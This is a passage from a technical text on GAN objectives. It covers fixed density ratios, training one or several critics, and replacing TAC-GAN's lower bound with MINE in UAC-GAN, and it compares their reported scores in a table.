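Even a perfect ratio can give the wrong update if it is held fixed while the generator moves, as in Yi and colleagues' experiment. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f_G leaves the divergence unchanged, because p/q averages 1 under Q, but it changes the direction in which the samples move when the ratio is fixed. The correct objective for a fixed ratio is f(r) − r f′(r), which is the generator's part of the variational bound. This equals f(r) up to a constant for KL(Q‖P), but not for most other divergences.

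Yet Poole and colleagues' generators did learn with the KL(P‖Q) objective. On small colour photographs, it gave more varied colours and subjects than objectives that penalize omissions lightly, which produced too many greens and browns. The generators probably learned because r log r falls as r rises towards 1/e, or 0.37. Samples that the critic rates below 0.27 therefore move in the right direction, and most generated photographs may stay below that level. Poole and colleagues judged variety by eye, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the choice of objective, and it doesn't test whether the divergence fell.

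### Training the critic longer, or training several

Training the critic more can reduce the gap between the bound and the divergence, and a small gap at the final generator means a small regret. This requires a critic class that can detect the generator's faults, enough data to train the critic, and an optimizer that finds the right critic in the class. The score alone is not enough to verify all three. The extra training also adds computation to each generator update, and with the original GAN loss, the generator's gradient can vanish unless the critic's slope is limited. Unrolled GANs simulate some of the extra critic steps inside the generator's objective, which takes a similar amount of computation.

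Several critics can cover more faults than one. Since each score is a lower bound, so is the highest:

$$\max_k L(\theta,T_k)\;\le\;D(\theta).$$

Averaging the critics' scores also gives a valid lower bound, but a looser one than taking the maximum. In the two-bit example, if each of two critics receives one bit, a generator whose second bit is stuck scores 0 with the first critic and 0.216 with the second. The maximum equals the true JS, and the average is half of it. Neither critic detects a generator that copies its first bit into the second.

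Additional critics help only if they miss different discrepancies between the distributions. Critics with the same architecture and different starting weights can compensate for each other's training failures, but they share the limits of that architecture. K critics take roughly K times the computation of one, and the result is still a lower bound.

### Replacing one lower bound with another

One fix for the auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, leaves the direction of optimization unchanged. The AC-GAN's generator produces pictures for a requested label and is rewarded when a classifier recovers that label. It therefore tends to produce pictures far from the boundaries between classes, which makes each class less varied. *Unbiased Auxiliary Classifier GANs with MINE* traces this to a missing term in the objective, the negative conditional entropy of the label given the picture. Adding this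 term means minimizing the mutual information between picture and label.

The Twin Auxiliary Classifier GAN (TAC-GAN) estimates the missing term from below, with the second classifier C that it trains the generator against:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log C(y|x)]\;\le\;-H(Y|X).$$

The proposed replacement, UAC-GAN, substitutes MINE. This too is a lower bound, and the generator still lowers it.

The substitution can at least make the bound tighter. From any classifier C, one can build the critic T(x,y) = log C(y|x) − log p(y). The average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound reduces to

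$$\mathbb{E}[\log C(y|x)]+H(Y),$$

the same bound as TAC-GAN's, apart from the constant. If the MINE network can represent all such critics, its best exact score is at least as high as the best classifier's. But the generator still gains by hiding information from the network. Estimated from samples, MINE can also exceed the true information, and then the generator is punished for information that its pictures don't carry.

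The UAC-GAN paper proves that TAC-GAN's generator has a degenerate best response when its two classifiers are fixed and disagree. The generator gives each picture only the label with the lowest ratio of the second classifier's probability to the first's. A fixed MINE critic creates much the same incentive. If the overall distribution of pictures stays the same, the logarithmic term is constant and the rest of the objective is linear in the label probabilities, so giving each picture a single label again scores best.

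The results nevertheless favour UAC-GAN. The first row of the table gives the maximum mean discrepancy from a mixture of three Gaussians, and the other rows give FID. Lower is better for both metrics.

| Data | AC-GAN | TAC-GAN | UAC-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 52.348 | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.17 | 3.70 | 3.68 |
| Small colour photographs | 47.75 | 54.91 | 43.04 |

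On the Gaussians, TAC-GAN and UAC-GAN both remove most of AC-GAN's error, and the difference between them is small compared with their reported spreads of 0.779 and 0.494, respectively. They are nearly equal on the digits. UAC-GAN has a clear advantage only on the photographs, where TAC-GAN did worse than the uncorrected AC-GAN.

UAC-GAN may work better in practice because its bound is tighter or its critic is easier to train. Both methods minimize a lower bound, which is the unsafe direction, so its advantage can't come from avoiding that problem. A true upper bound on this information, like the one in the information bottleneck, would require the density of the images for each label, which a GAN generator doesn't provide.
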